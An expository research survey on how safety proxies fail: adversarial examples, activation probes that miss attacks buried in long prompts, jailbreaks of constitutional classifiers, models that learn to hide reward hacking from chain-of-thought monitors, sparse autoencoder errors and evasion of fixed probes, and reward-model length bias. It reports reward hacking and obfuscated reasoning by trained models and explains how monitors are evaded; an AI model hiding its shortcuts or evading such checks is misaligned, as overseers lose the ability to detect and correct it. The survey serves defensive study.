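Someone can change a picture so slightly that people see no difference, and an image classifier will confidently give the wrong answer. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the errors come from real patterns in the data that people can't see. Many researchers had thought the errors were accidents of high-dimensional inputs or limited training data.

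They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

and robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each picture. A faint texture might have an average of 0.3, which helps a classifier. If an invisible change can always shift f by 0.5, the worst-case average is −0.2, and the texture now points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, robust or not.

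To test this idea, Ilyas and colleagues took a standard set of training pictures and chose a new class at random for each one. They altered each picture slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to the new class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting collection looks mislabelled throughout, with dogs marked as ships and trucks as cats. A new network trained on this collection nevertheless classified normal, correctly labelled pictures well.

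The new network could succeed only because the alterations added patterns that real members of the new class also have. If the alterations had exploited only quirks of the first classifier, the network would have learned nothing about real dogs or ships. In a harder version, all pictures from one original class received the same new label, so every dog might be labelled "frog". A network that learned from visible shapes would then call real dogs frogs, but the networks still did better than chance on normal pictures.

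Someone who has never had access to the classifier can still predict these errors. Anyone with similar pictures can train their own network, and it will probably learn many of the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues use this to explain why a picture that fools one network often fools others.

The rival account is that some adversarial examples really are bugs. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing that generalizes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) goes further and disputes that the fragile patterns should be called features. It argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

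Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found that some altered pictures fool a classifier by using features of the data, while others exploit bugs in that particular classifier. To tell them apart, they trained four more copies of the classifier from different random starting points and checked whether each altered picture also changed the copies' outputs. They counted an alteration as exploiting a bug if it fooled only the original, since one that also changed the copies' outputs had probably used a feature of the data. Very small alterations often exploited bugs, while larger ones mostly exploited features.

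Random changes to the input also affect the two kinds of error differently. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to pictures that had fooled a classifier. Ordinary adversarial examples still got the attacker's chosen label 95.1% of the time. Among examples built to fool only one network, 3.9% kept that label and 85.7% went back to the correct one. Like the hashing verifier's errors, bugs are constant but have no pattern that carries over, so a little random variation removes most of them, though it does little against errors that follow the data.

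Fragile features are hard to remove from training data. Ilyas and colleagues built a second dataset meant to contain only robust features, and an ordinary network trained on it gained some resistance to attack. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, their network was 2.0% accurate under a standard attack, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly on attacked pictures. Their measurements suggest that the dataset still contained fragile features.

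### Long prompts

In these experiments, the attacker had to keep the picture looking the same. People who attack a language model's safeguards can write whatever they like, so properties as simple as prompt length may determine whether a classifier detects the attack.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input. It needs little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on short attacks and on attacks placed among ordinary code in long prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

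The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores +4, each token of ordinary code scores −1, and the probe flags any input with an average above 0. A 100-token request on its own averages +4 and is flagged. Surrounding it with 900 tokens of code lowers the average to −0.5, so the probe misses it. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but small weights on hundreds of thousands of tokens can still outweigh large weights on a hundred.

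| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe with ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 44.0% |
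| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

Prompt length predicted the attention probe's misses extremely well. Training on long prompts nearly removed the pattern but was 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues got most of the same benefit without any long training prompts by changing how the probe combines its scores. Their preferred probe takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages, so additional code can no longer dilute the score of a harmful passage. A probe that relied on the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts, because in a prompt of nearly a million tokens, some harmless token will probably score high.

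Neither repair helped much with disguised attacks. Kramár and colleagues had another model rewrite short attacks to hide their purpose, and checked that the replies were still harmful. The attention probe missed 43.4% of these attacks before either repair, 35.5% after training on long prompts and 42.5% with ten-token windows. The comparison is rough because each probe had its own alarm threshold. Still, a developer who had tested only for failures on long prompts would have seen the miss rate fall from 88% to 3% or less and might have thought the probe was nearly fixed.

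The number of turns and the subject matter also predicted errors. The preferred probe missed 26.3% of attacks that unfolded over several turns of a conversation, about three times its miss rate for short attacks, although its training data had included such conversations. It falsely flagged 6.7% of harmless questions about computer security, compared with 0.7% of other short harmless prompts. The thresholds came from a formula that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, because attacks are rare and a classifier that constantly interrupts ordinary users is of little use.

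Kramár and colleagues also sent prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash when the probe's score fell in an uncertain range. Sending about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either classifier alone, although these estimates are very uncertain. But if a probe gives a long attack a confidently low score, as the averaging probe would in the example above, the prompt never reaches the second classifier.

Testing for evasion also requires a proxy for success, and that proxy can have exploitable errors. Kramár and colleagues searched for attacks their classifiers would miss using AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly revise a program and keeps the best-scoring versions. In early runs, some of the attacks scored well by crashing the server, because the scorer counted a missing reply as a success. Kramár and colleagues changed the scorer to count it as a failure, and they write that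 surprises like this were common.

### Replies that look harmless on their own

Anthropic's classifiers had a different pattern of misses, and the main fix was to give the classifier more text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which used one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples written from a "constitution", a document that defines harmful and acceptable content.

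Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that successful attacks on this system tended to be of two kinds. Some spread a harmful request over many harmless-looking pieces of a prompt. Others got the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so that it made sense only alongside the prompt.

Retraining the reply classifier on its misses could not have fixed the second kind completely. A reply can be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another where the prompt has given its words a different meaning, but a classifier that sees only the reply must classify it the same way both times. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that evaluates the reply together with the prompt, using their existing prompt classifier without any special retraining.

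For the comparison between systems, paid attackers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that get past a model's safeguards on most of the forbidden questions in a domain. A universal jailbreak reveals a predictable error, because anyone who knows the strategy can predict misses on questions nobody has tried yet. The attackers had eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

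| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier for both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| The same, with a cheaper classifier screening first | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final system, with a probe screening first | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The rates fall in the expected order, but the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally vulnerable, chance would favour the second by at least this much about a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger if we combine the three later systems, which all evaluate the prompt and reply together. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and a difference at least that large from the first system would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. This calculation assumes the discoveries were independent, and the tests also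 differed in other ways, including the protected model and the payments for successful attacks.

Evasion also leaves the attacker with a worse result, as it did the spammer. Cunningham and colleagues measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered difficult science questions while following two of the evasive strategies. Its accuracy was 74.2% normally, 32.3% with one strategy and 49% with the other. The gap between the two strategies worried them because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy even less.

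The final system screens all traffic with a probe, passes about 5.5% of it to a language model trained as a classifier, and combines the two scores. On attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores were less similar to the language model's than another text classifier's were, which probably explains why the combination worked so well. Combining judges helps less when they share errors, as the section on repairs discusses. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and nobody found a universal jailbreak for it in more than 1,700 hours of attempts. However, experts working outside the payment scheme found universal jailbreaks for the system in the table's third row, with substantial effort and automated tools. The low rates in the table therefore reflect attempts by the people who took part, and someone more skilled or more patient may do better.

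### Training that acts on written reasoning

The attackers described so far were people, or programs working for them. A model can also learn to evade a monitor during training. The clearest recent example involves a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought.

An agent's reasoning is useful to a monitor because models often write down what they are about to do. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that a language model monitoring a coding agent for reward hacking did much better when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs. The obvious weakness of such a monitor is that it can miss shortcuts the agent takes but never mentions.

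Training can make such silent shortcuts more common if it acts on the reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) estimates the effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, so someone who watched only the reasoning would have thought the model was hacking less. But signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

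Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the number rose in line with the signs of them in its solutions. It would have mentioned 89 of 100 shortcuts at the start and 80 of 126 by the end. A perfect reader of its reasoning would have caught only a tenth fewer shortcuts by the end, but the number missed would have quadrupled, from 11 to 46. The much larger fall in hacking terms may mean that the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts but used fewer or vaguer words for them, making them harder for a real monitor to notice.

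Penalising a model for discussing shortcuts in its reasoning can favour taking them without discussing them. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task earns 0.4 points on average, a shortcut earns 1 point, and discussing a shortcut in the reasoning loses 0.8 points. A shortcut that the model discusses then earns 0.2 points, less than an honest attempt, as intended. But the model still earns 1 point if it takes the shortcut without discussing it, and a larger penalty wouldn't change that. Without the penalty, both kinds of shortcut earn 1 point, so the reward doesn't favour leaving the shortcut out of the reasoning.

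In a similar comparison run, Google hid the reasoning from the training signal, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which fits this explanation. Yudkowsky had predicted this kind of result from principle in his item 27.

The trigger in this case was the model's silence about a shortcut it had taken. Whether a monitor of the model's reasoning can catch a shortcut depends largely on whether the model mentions it. Developers could have predicted these misses before training began. They could also have seen that the model was able to produce the trigger, because it already left 11% of its shortcuts unmentioned. But they couldn't have fixed the monitor by making it flag reasoning that mentions no shortcut, because reasoning that leads to an honest solution doesn't mention one either. To tell the two apart, a monitor needs other evidence, such as signs of a shortcut in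 the solution.

Some researchers conclude that developers should never train on the evidence they use to detect misbehaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz defends this rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, citing OpenAI's finding that models under enough training pressure learned to hide their intentions in their reasoning. Developers have accidentally broken the rule. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of episodes, and that this was at least the company's second such accident.

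Leaving the reasoning out of the training signal may not be enough either. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments in which a model could solve a task by reading an answer it was not supposed to use. Training penalized the model for referring to that answer in its final output but did not score its reasoning. The references almost disappeared from the reasoning too, but the model kept using the answer, and its performance on the task did not change. Replacing the penalty on particular words with a penalty from an AI judge had a similar effect. The same network writes both the reasoning and the output, so a habit of not mentioning something can probably spread from one to the other. Developers who rely on reasoning as evidence would therefore need to check it even if training never scored it, for instance by counting how often the reasoning mentions a shortcut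 when the solution shows signs of one.

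## What feature dictionaries leave out

A model that leaves a shortcut out of its written reasoning still has to compute the shortcut, so its activations may contain evidence that its text does not. But activations are hard to interpret. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of a few thousand numbers, and each number may respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share dimensions. Sparse autoencoders are the best-known tool for separating the features.

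### How a sparse autoencoder works

Write h for the activation of one token at one layer. The autoencoder computes

z = σ(W(h − b) + c)

ĥ = Dz + b.

The first line is the encoder. It turns h into a much longer list z, with one entry for each feature, and the function σ sets most of the entries to zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength in z. The result, ĥ, is a reconstruction of h. Training chooses W, D, b and c to minimize

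‖h − ĥ‖² + a penalty for using too many features,

where ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction.

Early versions penalized the sum of the strengths. TopK autoencoders need no penalty because σ keeps only the k largest entries. JumpReLU autoencoders set every entry below a learned threshold to zero and penalize the number of entries that remain.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (3.2, 4.1), b is zero, and one feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8). At a strength of 5.2, that feature alone gives the reconstruction (3.12, 4.16). A real dictionary might have 16,000 or 131,000 features, with about 60 active on a typical token.

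Safety researchers hope to use dictionaries to find concepts that nobody thought to look for, the use that *Position* (2025) recommends. They can also raise an alarm when a known feature becomes active, or steer the model by adding the feature's direction to its activations. Simpler methods often work better for detection and steering. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Shi, Li and colleagues review comparisons in which ordinary probes detected concepts more accurately than dictionary features did, and prompting or fine-tuning steered models more effectively.

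### The error vector

The part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct is its error vector:

e(h) = h − ĥ.

In the example it is (0.08, −0.06). The sign is the reverse of the one used for other proxies, but this does not affect what follows.

Researchers can measure this error without trusted labels, because the true activation is available for every token. This makes it unusually easy to audit how well a dictionary reconstructs activations. But safety researchers want to know which features the model itself is using, and nobody has trusted labels for that.

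Estimates of how much dictionaries leave out depend on the measure, and Shi and colleagues list several. In a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in activations. In an 18-layer model, researchers using a related kind of dictionary found that 39% of the influence they traced passed through the dictionary's errors. In chess models, where researchers know the true position, the best dictionaries scored 0.85 at recovering the board from their features. Linear probes on the same activations scored 0.98, so the activations contained information that the dictionaries partly lost.

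### Forecasting the error from the activation

Anyone who has the dictionary can calculate its error exactly by running it and subtracting its output from the original activation, so a powerful enough predictor could predict the error perfectly. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) measured how much of the error a linear function of the activation could predict.

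Engels and colleagues studied 329 existing dictionaries for three language models (the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1). They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. Dictionaries reconstruct early tokens more easily, so they dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, which left about 247,000 activations. They fitted their regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

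The first regression predicts the size of the error:

‖e(h)‖² ≈ a·h + constant.

Engels and colleagues report that it explained 70 to 95% of the variance, although their layer-by-layer results are lower in the first and last few layers. Other predictors, such as the token's identity, the number of active features and the activation's length, did much worse except in the earliest layers.

The second regression predicts the error itself, using a matrix B:

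e(h) ≈ Bh + constant.

This explained between 15% and 72% of the variance, depending on the dictionary. The share was lower for dictionaries that had more features or used more of them per token.

Shi and colleagues point out that these percentages are averages over the coordinates of the error vector, so they can differ from the share of total variance explained. For example, suppose an error has two coordinates, with variances 9 and 1, and a regression explains 10% of the first and 90% of the second. The average is 50%, but the regression explains only 18% of the total variance.

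Engels and colleagues also compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer of the larger Gemma model. They predicted a larger dictionary's squared error on each token by multiplying a smaller dictionary's squared error by a single constant. The predictions were good, though less so when the dictionaries differed greatly in size. Larger dictionaries had smaller errors, but the tokens with the largest errors were mostly the same.

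Shrinkage alone does not explain the second regression's result. A penalty on feature strengths makes them systematically too small, so the reconstruction is shorter than the activation, and a linear function can easily predict the missing length. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% too short. But if the regression were only restoring this length, its predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The actual similarity was about 0.5, so only about a quarter of the predicted error's squared length lay along the activation.

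### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues call the predicted part, Bh, the "linear error" and the rest the "nonlinear error". They then tested whether the two parts differ in other ways.

| Test | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of adding features to the dictionary | Shrinks | Stays roughly constant in middle layers |
| How well the activation predicts its size | Better | Worse |
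| Variance that a new dictionary trained on it leaves unexplained | 54% | 59% |
| Interpretability of the new dictionary's features | About 5 points higher | About 5 points lower |
| Effect on the model's predictions | Roughly in proportion to its size | Roughly in proportion to its size |

For the third and fourth tests, they chose a dictionary with 16,000 features whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large, and trained a new dictionary on each type of error. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each new feature from examples that activated it strongly, then use only that description to predict whether the feature would be active on other text.

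For the last test, they replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, which made the model worse at predicting text. They then added back the linear and nonlinear parts of the error, one at a time. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have restored slightly more. The nonlinear error therefore also affects the model's predictions.

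Gaps of 5 points, measured on one dictionary, are modest. The first test gives the strongest reason to separate the two parts, but in the other layers that Engels and colleagues examined, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew. They had too few dictionaries in those layers to be sure of this.

They explain the pattern by dividing the error into three sources. The dictionary may not have learned some features yet. Some of the activation may be dense, meaning no small set of features describes it. The dictionary may also introduce its own errors by using the wrong strengths or slightly wrong directions for features it has learned. Unlearned features are easy for a linear function to predict if they lie in directions that the learned ones barely use. Errors the dictionary introduces are harder to predict because the encoder is nonlinear.

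Engels and colleagues tested this account on artificial activations. They treated a dictionary's reconstructions as the true activations, removed some features from the dictionary and added known amounts of two kinds of noise, one to imitate the dense part and the other the introduced errors. Their estimates of the two quantities correlated with the amounts of added noise at 0.98 and 0.90. The method did not work on sums of random directions, however, so it depends on activations having a structure like the one dictionaries produce.

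A better encoder doesn't seem to remove the nonlinear error. When Engels and colleagues kept a dictionary's directions but used a slower search to choose the active features and their strengths, the total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. Dictionaries trained on earlier components of the model could predict between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error.

### Whether the errors are worse than random ones

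An error of a given length may change a model's predictions a lot or hardly at all, depending on its direction. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, tested this in GPT-2 small, an old model with 12 layers. He replaced activations with their dictionary reconstructions on 2 million tokens and measured the KL divergence between the model's original and new predictions. He then repeated this with random points at the same distance from the original activations.

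The reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. The gap persisted when Gurnee replaced the activation of only one token, and shrinkage did not explain it. For dictionaries trained on the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee concluded that the dictionaries' errors were systematic, and that reducing the length of those errors might not make the reconstructions more faithful.

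Others suspected that the random errors were too easy a comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a random direction is mostly made up of directions that have little effect on the model's output. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, found that small random changes to GPT-2's activations had little effect on its output, as if the model were suppressing noise. Moving an activation towards another real one had a larger effect. They didn't test dictionary errors, and in a later note they say they are less confident in the second result, because moving one activation towards another also subtracts part of the first.

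Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, built a comparison without this flaw. They generated pairs of random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and used the difference within each pair as the direction of the random error. They confirmed Gurnee's original measurement, but the dictionary errors no longer looked unusually harmful against the new comparison, because they did more damage than the random errors in some layers and less in others.

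This seems to explain most of the puzzle for GPT-2 small, though not the variation between layers. The errors are about as harmful as other errors in directions that real activations use. This is expected if a dictionary leaves out real features, so the result doesn't show that the omissions are harmless.

### Why a less predictable error isn't a safer one

The results of Engels and colleagues show why it would be a mistake for a developer to use the second regression as a safety test and prefer the dictionary whose error it predicts least well. Such a test would make sense if predictable errors were the dangerous ones.

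Shi and colleagues give the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to the unexplained variance of dictionaries for the larger Gemma model. With m features, it is

0.186 + 2.708 × m^(−0.317).

This gives about 31% for a dictionary with 16,000 features, where the linear and nonlinear errors were about equal, so each accounts for 15 or 16 percentage points. With 131,000 features, the curve gives 25%. If the nonlinear error, which the regression cannot predict, hasn't changed, the linear error has fallen to 9 or 10 points, and its share of the total has dropped from a half to less than two fifths. The error has become less predictable because the larger dictionary includes some of the features the smaller one was missing.

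The larger dictionary is better, but its lower predictability doesn't show whether the remaining error is safe. According to the curve, even an infinitely large dictionary would leave 18.6% of the variance unexplained. Shi and colleagues warn that this figure extrapolates beyond the sizes anyone has measured and that nobody has proved such a limit exists.

A dictionary makes the same error every time it receives the same activation, so its nonlinear error is not random either. Similar activations will often produce similar errors, and a policy could learn that pattern even if a linear regression misses it.

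More specialized dictionaries show the same relationship. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares dictionaries trained on clinical text with general ones for the same Gemma model. On clinical text, the specialized dictionaries left smaller errors, and linear functions could predict a smaller share of them. An auditor who measured only predictability would see the improvement but could easily mistake it for evidence that the remaining error had no structure.

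### Errors that don't appear in the error vector

A dictionary can also reconstruct an activation perfectly and still mislead someone monitoring one of its features. Shi and colleagues describe a well-studied case called absorption. In a dictionary for the smaller Gemma model, one feature was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", because a more specific feature for "short" encoded the first letter instead.

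Absorption happens because it makes the sparsity penalty smaller. Suppose one direction represents "begins with S" and another, at right angles to it, represents "short". A dictionary with a feature for each direction needs both on the word "short", each with strength 1, for a total of 2. If the second feature instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct the same activation alone, with a strength of 1, or about 1.41 if every direction must have length 1. Both reconstructions are exact, so the sparsity penalty pushes training toward the one in which "begins with S" does not activate.

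Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves more generally that in an optimal dictionary of the standard type, no feature is active only when another feature is active. Such a dictionary therefore can't have both a feature for dogs that is active on every dog and a separate feature for labradors. If deception has common subtypes, a feature for deception might likewise be inactive on some of them. The error vector wouldn't reveal this to the researcher, because the reconstruction would still include the deception through other features.

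A feature's meaning can also change with the kind of text. Dorrell tested a GPT-2 small dictionary trained on English web pages. Its features satisfied his conditions on web pages and English Wikipedia, but some pairs violated them on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One feature responded to islands and beaches on web pages and to nested indentation in code. Someone who had labelled it from web pages would misread it on code, but could have predicted from the type of input alone that the label might be unreliable.

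Low reconstruction error is only weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from known features. Three of the four types of dictionary they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. Shi and colleagues add that nearly all of the recovered features were among the most frequent. Safety researchers often care about features that should be rare, such as an intention to deceive. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that a dictionary can recover all the true features if they are extremely sparse, but the proof assumes that two features are almost never active at once.

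A small omission can also matter more than a large one. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers split a model's representation of a concept into two parts, one of which held only 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping that part for the matching part of a second concept put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the larger part. This shows that the share of variance a dictionary explains may be a poor guide to how much of the model's behaviour it captures, although the experiment did not involve dictionary errors. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training to minimize squared error doesn't directly preserve any particular property that someone may later want to read from the reconstruction.

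### What happens when training pushes on activations

An omission at first only limits what people can see. It becomes exploitable when something is optimized against the dictionary, for example if developers penalize a model whenever its deception feature is active.

Searching for prompts that affect a chosen feature is already practical. *ADAPT* (2026) describes a method of searching for the prompts that activate a feature most strongly, to help people understand what the feature responds to. An attacker would instead search for a prompt that produces the harmful behaviour without activating the feature. Bailey and colleagues have shown that attacks can be optimized to get past defences that read activations, including those based on sparse autoencoders.

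The most informative training experiments use probes instead of dictionaries. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training two models that complied with harmful requests. Other software had removed one model's tendency to refuse. Each model wrote replies, a probe scored its activations for harmfulness, and training adjusted its weights to move the scores to the harmless side. A KL penalty limited other changes.

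When the probe stayed fixed, the model's activations soon crossed its boundary and satisfied it completely, but the model's behaviour changed little. Its replies still scored above 0.40 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. Refitting the probe to the model's current activations after every step made harmful replies much less common. The researchers used the same method to make a third model, Qwen3-14B, more honest. On a test of whether it contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of 16.

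The fixed probe had an error that the model could exploit. Exposure mattered less than in reinforcement learning because training calculated how each change in the activations would affect the probe's score, so the model didn't have to find a successful evasion by chance before training could reinforce it.

Training sometimes improved behaviour in unintended ways. The models trained against harmfulness probes almost never refused. When asked how to make a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Others wrote broken text. The honesty training had no such effect, and the model usually challenged false claims in the prompt.

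New probes could still detect both properties after training. Their AUROC for dishonesty was 0.98 or 0.99. For harmfulness it was between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. Mowshowitz's rule is not to train on the evidence used for monitoring, and this result is evidence against treating that rule as absolute. But the researchers fitted the new probes with labelled examples. A developer who relied on the old, fixed probe would have seen a perfect score even though the model was still harmful.

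Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, found less evasion when the probe only ranked finished replies. They had Gemma-3-1B write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, then trained it to prefer the reply a probe scored as least toxic over the one scored as most toxic. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and the probe used in training still had an AUROC of 0.977. In a second experiment, they added the probe's score to the training loss, so the model could lower the score directly by changing its activations. This produced 35% toxic replies, compared with 38% after ordinary fine-tuning, and the training probes became somewhat less accurate. Newly fitted probes were still accurate in both experiments. They ran each condition only once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so small differences may be noise.

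Some of the probes in the Zurich and Tübingen experiments work much like a feature dictionary. They turned activations into a sparse list of nonlinear features, as a sparse autoencoder's encoder does, and then classified the list. Models evaded these probes too when the probes stayed fixed. However, these probes learned features that separate harmful text from harmless text, while a dictionary learns features that reconstruct the activations. A dictionary's features may be easier to evade, because its training doesn't reward catching every harmful case, or harder, because hiding something from thousands of features at once could damage the model's other abilities.

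The link between predictable omissions and exploitation therefore remains untested for dictionaries. Nobody seems to have trained a model against a dictionary's features and then checked whether the hidden activity ended up in the part of the error that a regression could have predicted. In a simple experiment, researchers could fit both regressions before training, penalize one feature that tracks a known behaviour, and measure the linear and nonlinear errors again on examples where the behaviour persists. They would also have to check the other features, because absorption would let the behaviour move to an unmonitored feature and leave the error vector unchanged.

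## Repairing a known error and checking that the repair worked

A developer who can predict a proxy's error can subtract it from the score, retrain the proxy not to make it, add other judges that can outvote the proxy, or use a more reliable check to watch for the error during training. Each of these repairs has worked in some tests. But a repair can remove the error it targets and still leave the policy worse, and developers have rarely measured enough to know whether that happened.

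### Subtracting a feature from the score

If a reward model gives too much credit for length, the developer can take the credit away. Let r(x) be the score and φ(x) the feature, such as the number of tokens in the reply. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues write the repaired score as

r′(x) = r(x) − g φ(x),

where g is the feature's coefficient in a linear regression of the score on all the features the developer tracks, fitted on the audit distribution. Suppose g is 0.4 points per 100 tokens. A reply of 300 tokens then loses 1.2 points and one of 100 tokens loses 0.4, so if the longer reply used to lead by 0.5 points, it now trails by 0.3. The removal of bias directions by Fein and colleagues is a similar repair that works on the reward model's activations instead of its score.

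Subtraction is easy because it needs no retraining or trusted labels. But without trusted labels, the developer can't tell how much of the length effect reflects better replies. If longer replies really are better by 0.3 points per 100 tokens, subtracting 0.4 overcorrects. With trusted labels, the developer could instead regress the residual on length and subtract the right amount, 0.1, much as the multiaccuracy correction does.

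Rerunning the regression on the same data does not test the repair, because the coefficient for length will be exactly zero and the others will be unchanged, whatever the repair does to a policy.

A repair can also pass a test on pooled data and fail when a policy uses it. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point each to replies of 100 and 120 tokens to an easy prompt, and 3 points each to replies of 300 and 320 tokens to another prompt. Across all four replies, the score rises by about 1 point per 100 tokens. After that trend is subtracted, the longer reply to each prompt scores 0.2 points lower than the shorter one, although the two had scored equally before. Selection and GRPO compare replies to the same prompt, so the repair introduces a bias towards short replies.

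Lamparth and colleagues retested a repair by Huang and colleagues (2025), which subtracts a smooth curve instead of a straight line. Five reward models each chose the best of 64 replies to general instructions. The repair lowered the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 across all replies, but raised it from 0.10 to 0.12 among replies to the same prompt. In comparisons that adjusted for length, the repair made two reward models' choices slightly worse and two others' slightly better. On school mathematics problems, it reduced the share of correct choices by one reward model from 71.5% to 67.9%.

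Fein and colleagues' method did better in the same test, improving the choices of four of the five reward models. With AllenAI's model, however, the repaired choices won only 46.2% of comparisons.

### Training the error away

Developers can also separate length from quality while training the reward model. ODIN (Chen et al., 2024) gives the reward model two outputs. Training teaches them to predict people's choices together, and pushes one to correlate with length and the other not to. The developer then discards the length output and trains the policy on the other.

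According to Lamparth and colleagues, ODIN reduced the quality output's correlation with length to nearly zero and largely preserved its accuracy. Policies trained on it also scored better than ordinary policies at the same reply length. Two later groups failed to reproduce the benefit. In one comparison, the ODIN policy won 28% of the time and lost 31%, but its replies were shorter, whereas the original test compared policies at the same reply length. In the other, the ODIN policy did worse than the model it started from, which may mean that the training itself had failed.

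Separating length from quality can also remove information that people want. On prompts where annotators preferred the longer reply, both ODIN's approach and balancing the training data by length more than doubled the reward model's failure rate. A later version of ODIN keeps the length output and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt. A policy trained with this version won 37% of comparisons with an ordinary policy and lost 28%, and its replies were shorter.

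Retraining on discovered failures has had mixed results. When Bharadwaj and colleagues tried it, disagreement with people fell overall but rose for flattery. A broader method, RRM (2025), doesn't require the developer to name the weakness. It adds comparisons in which the losing reply was written for a different prompt. Because some of these losing replies are polished and confident, those qualities become less useful for predicting the winner. A policy trained with RRM won 52.5% of length-adjusted comparisons on a standard benchmark, compared with 33.5% for one trained with the ordinary reward model. But the repaired reward model's accuracy on reasoning comparisons fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

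### Combining several judges

If nine judges each pass 20% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, a majority vote would pass only about 2%. If all nine make the same mistakes, the vote still passes 20% and uses nine times as much compute as a single judge.

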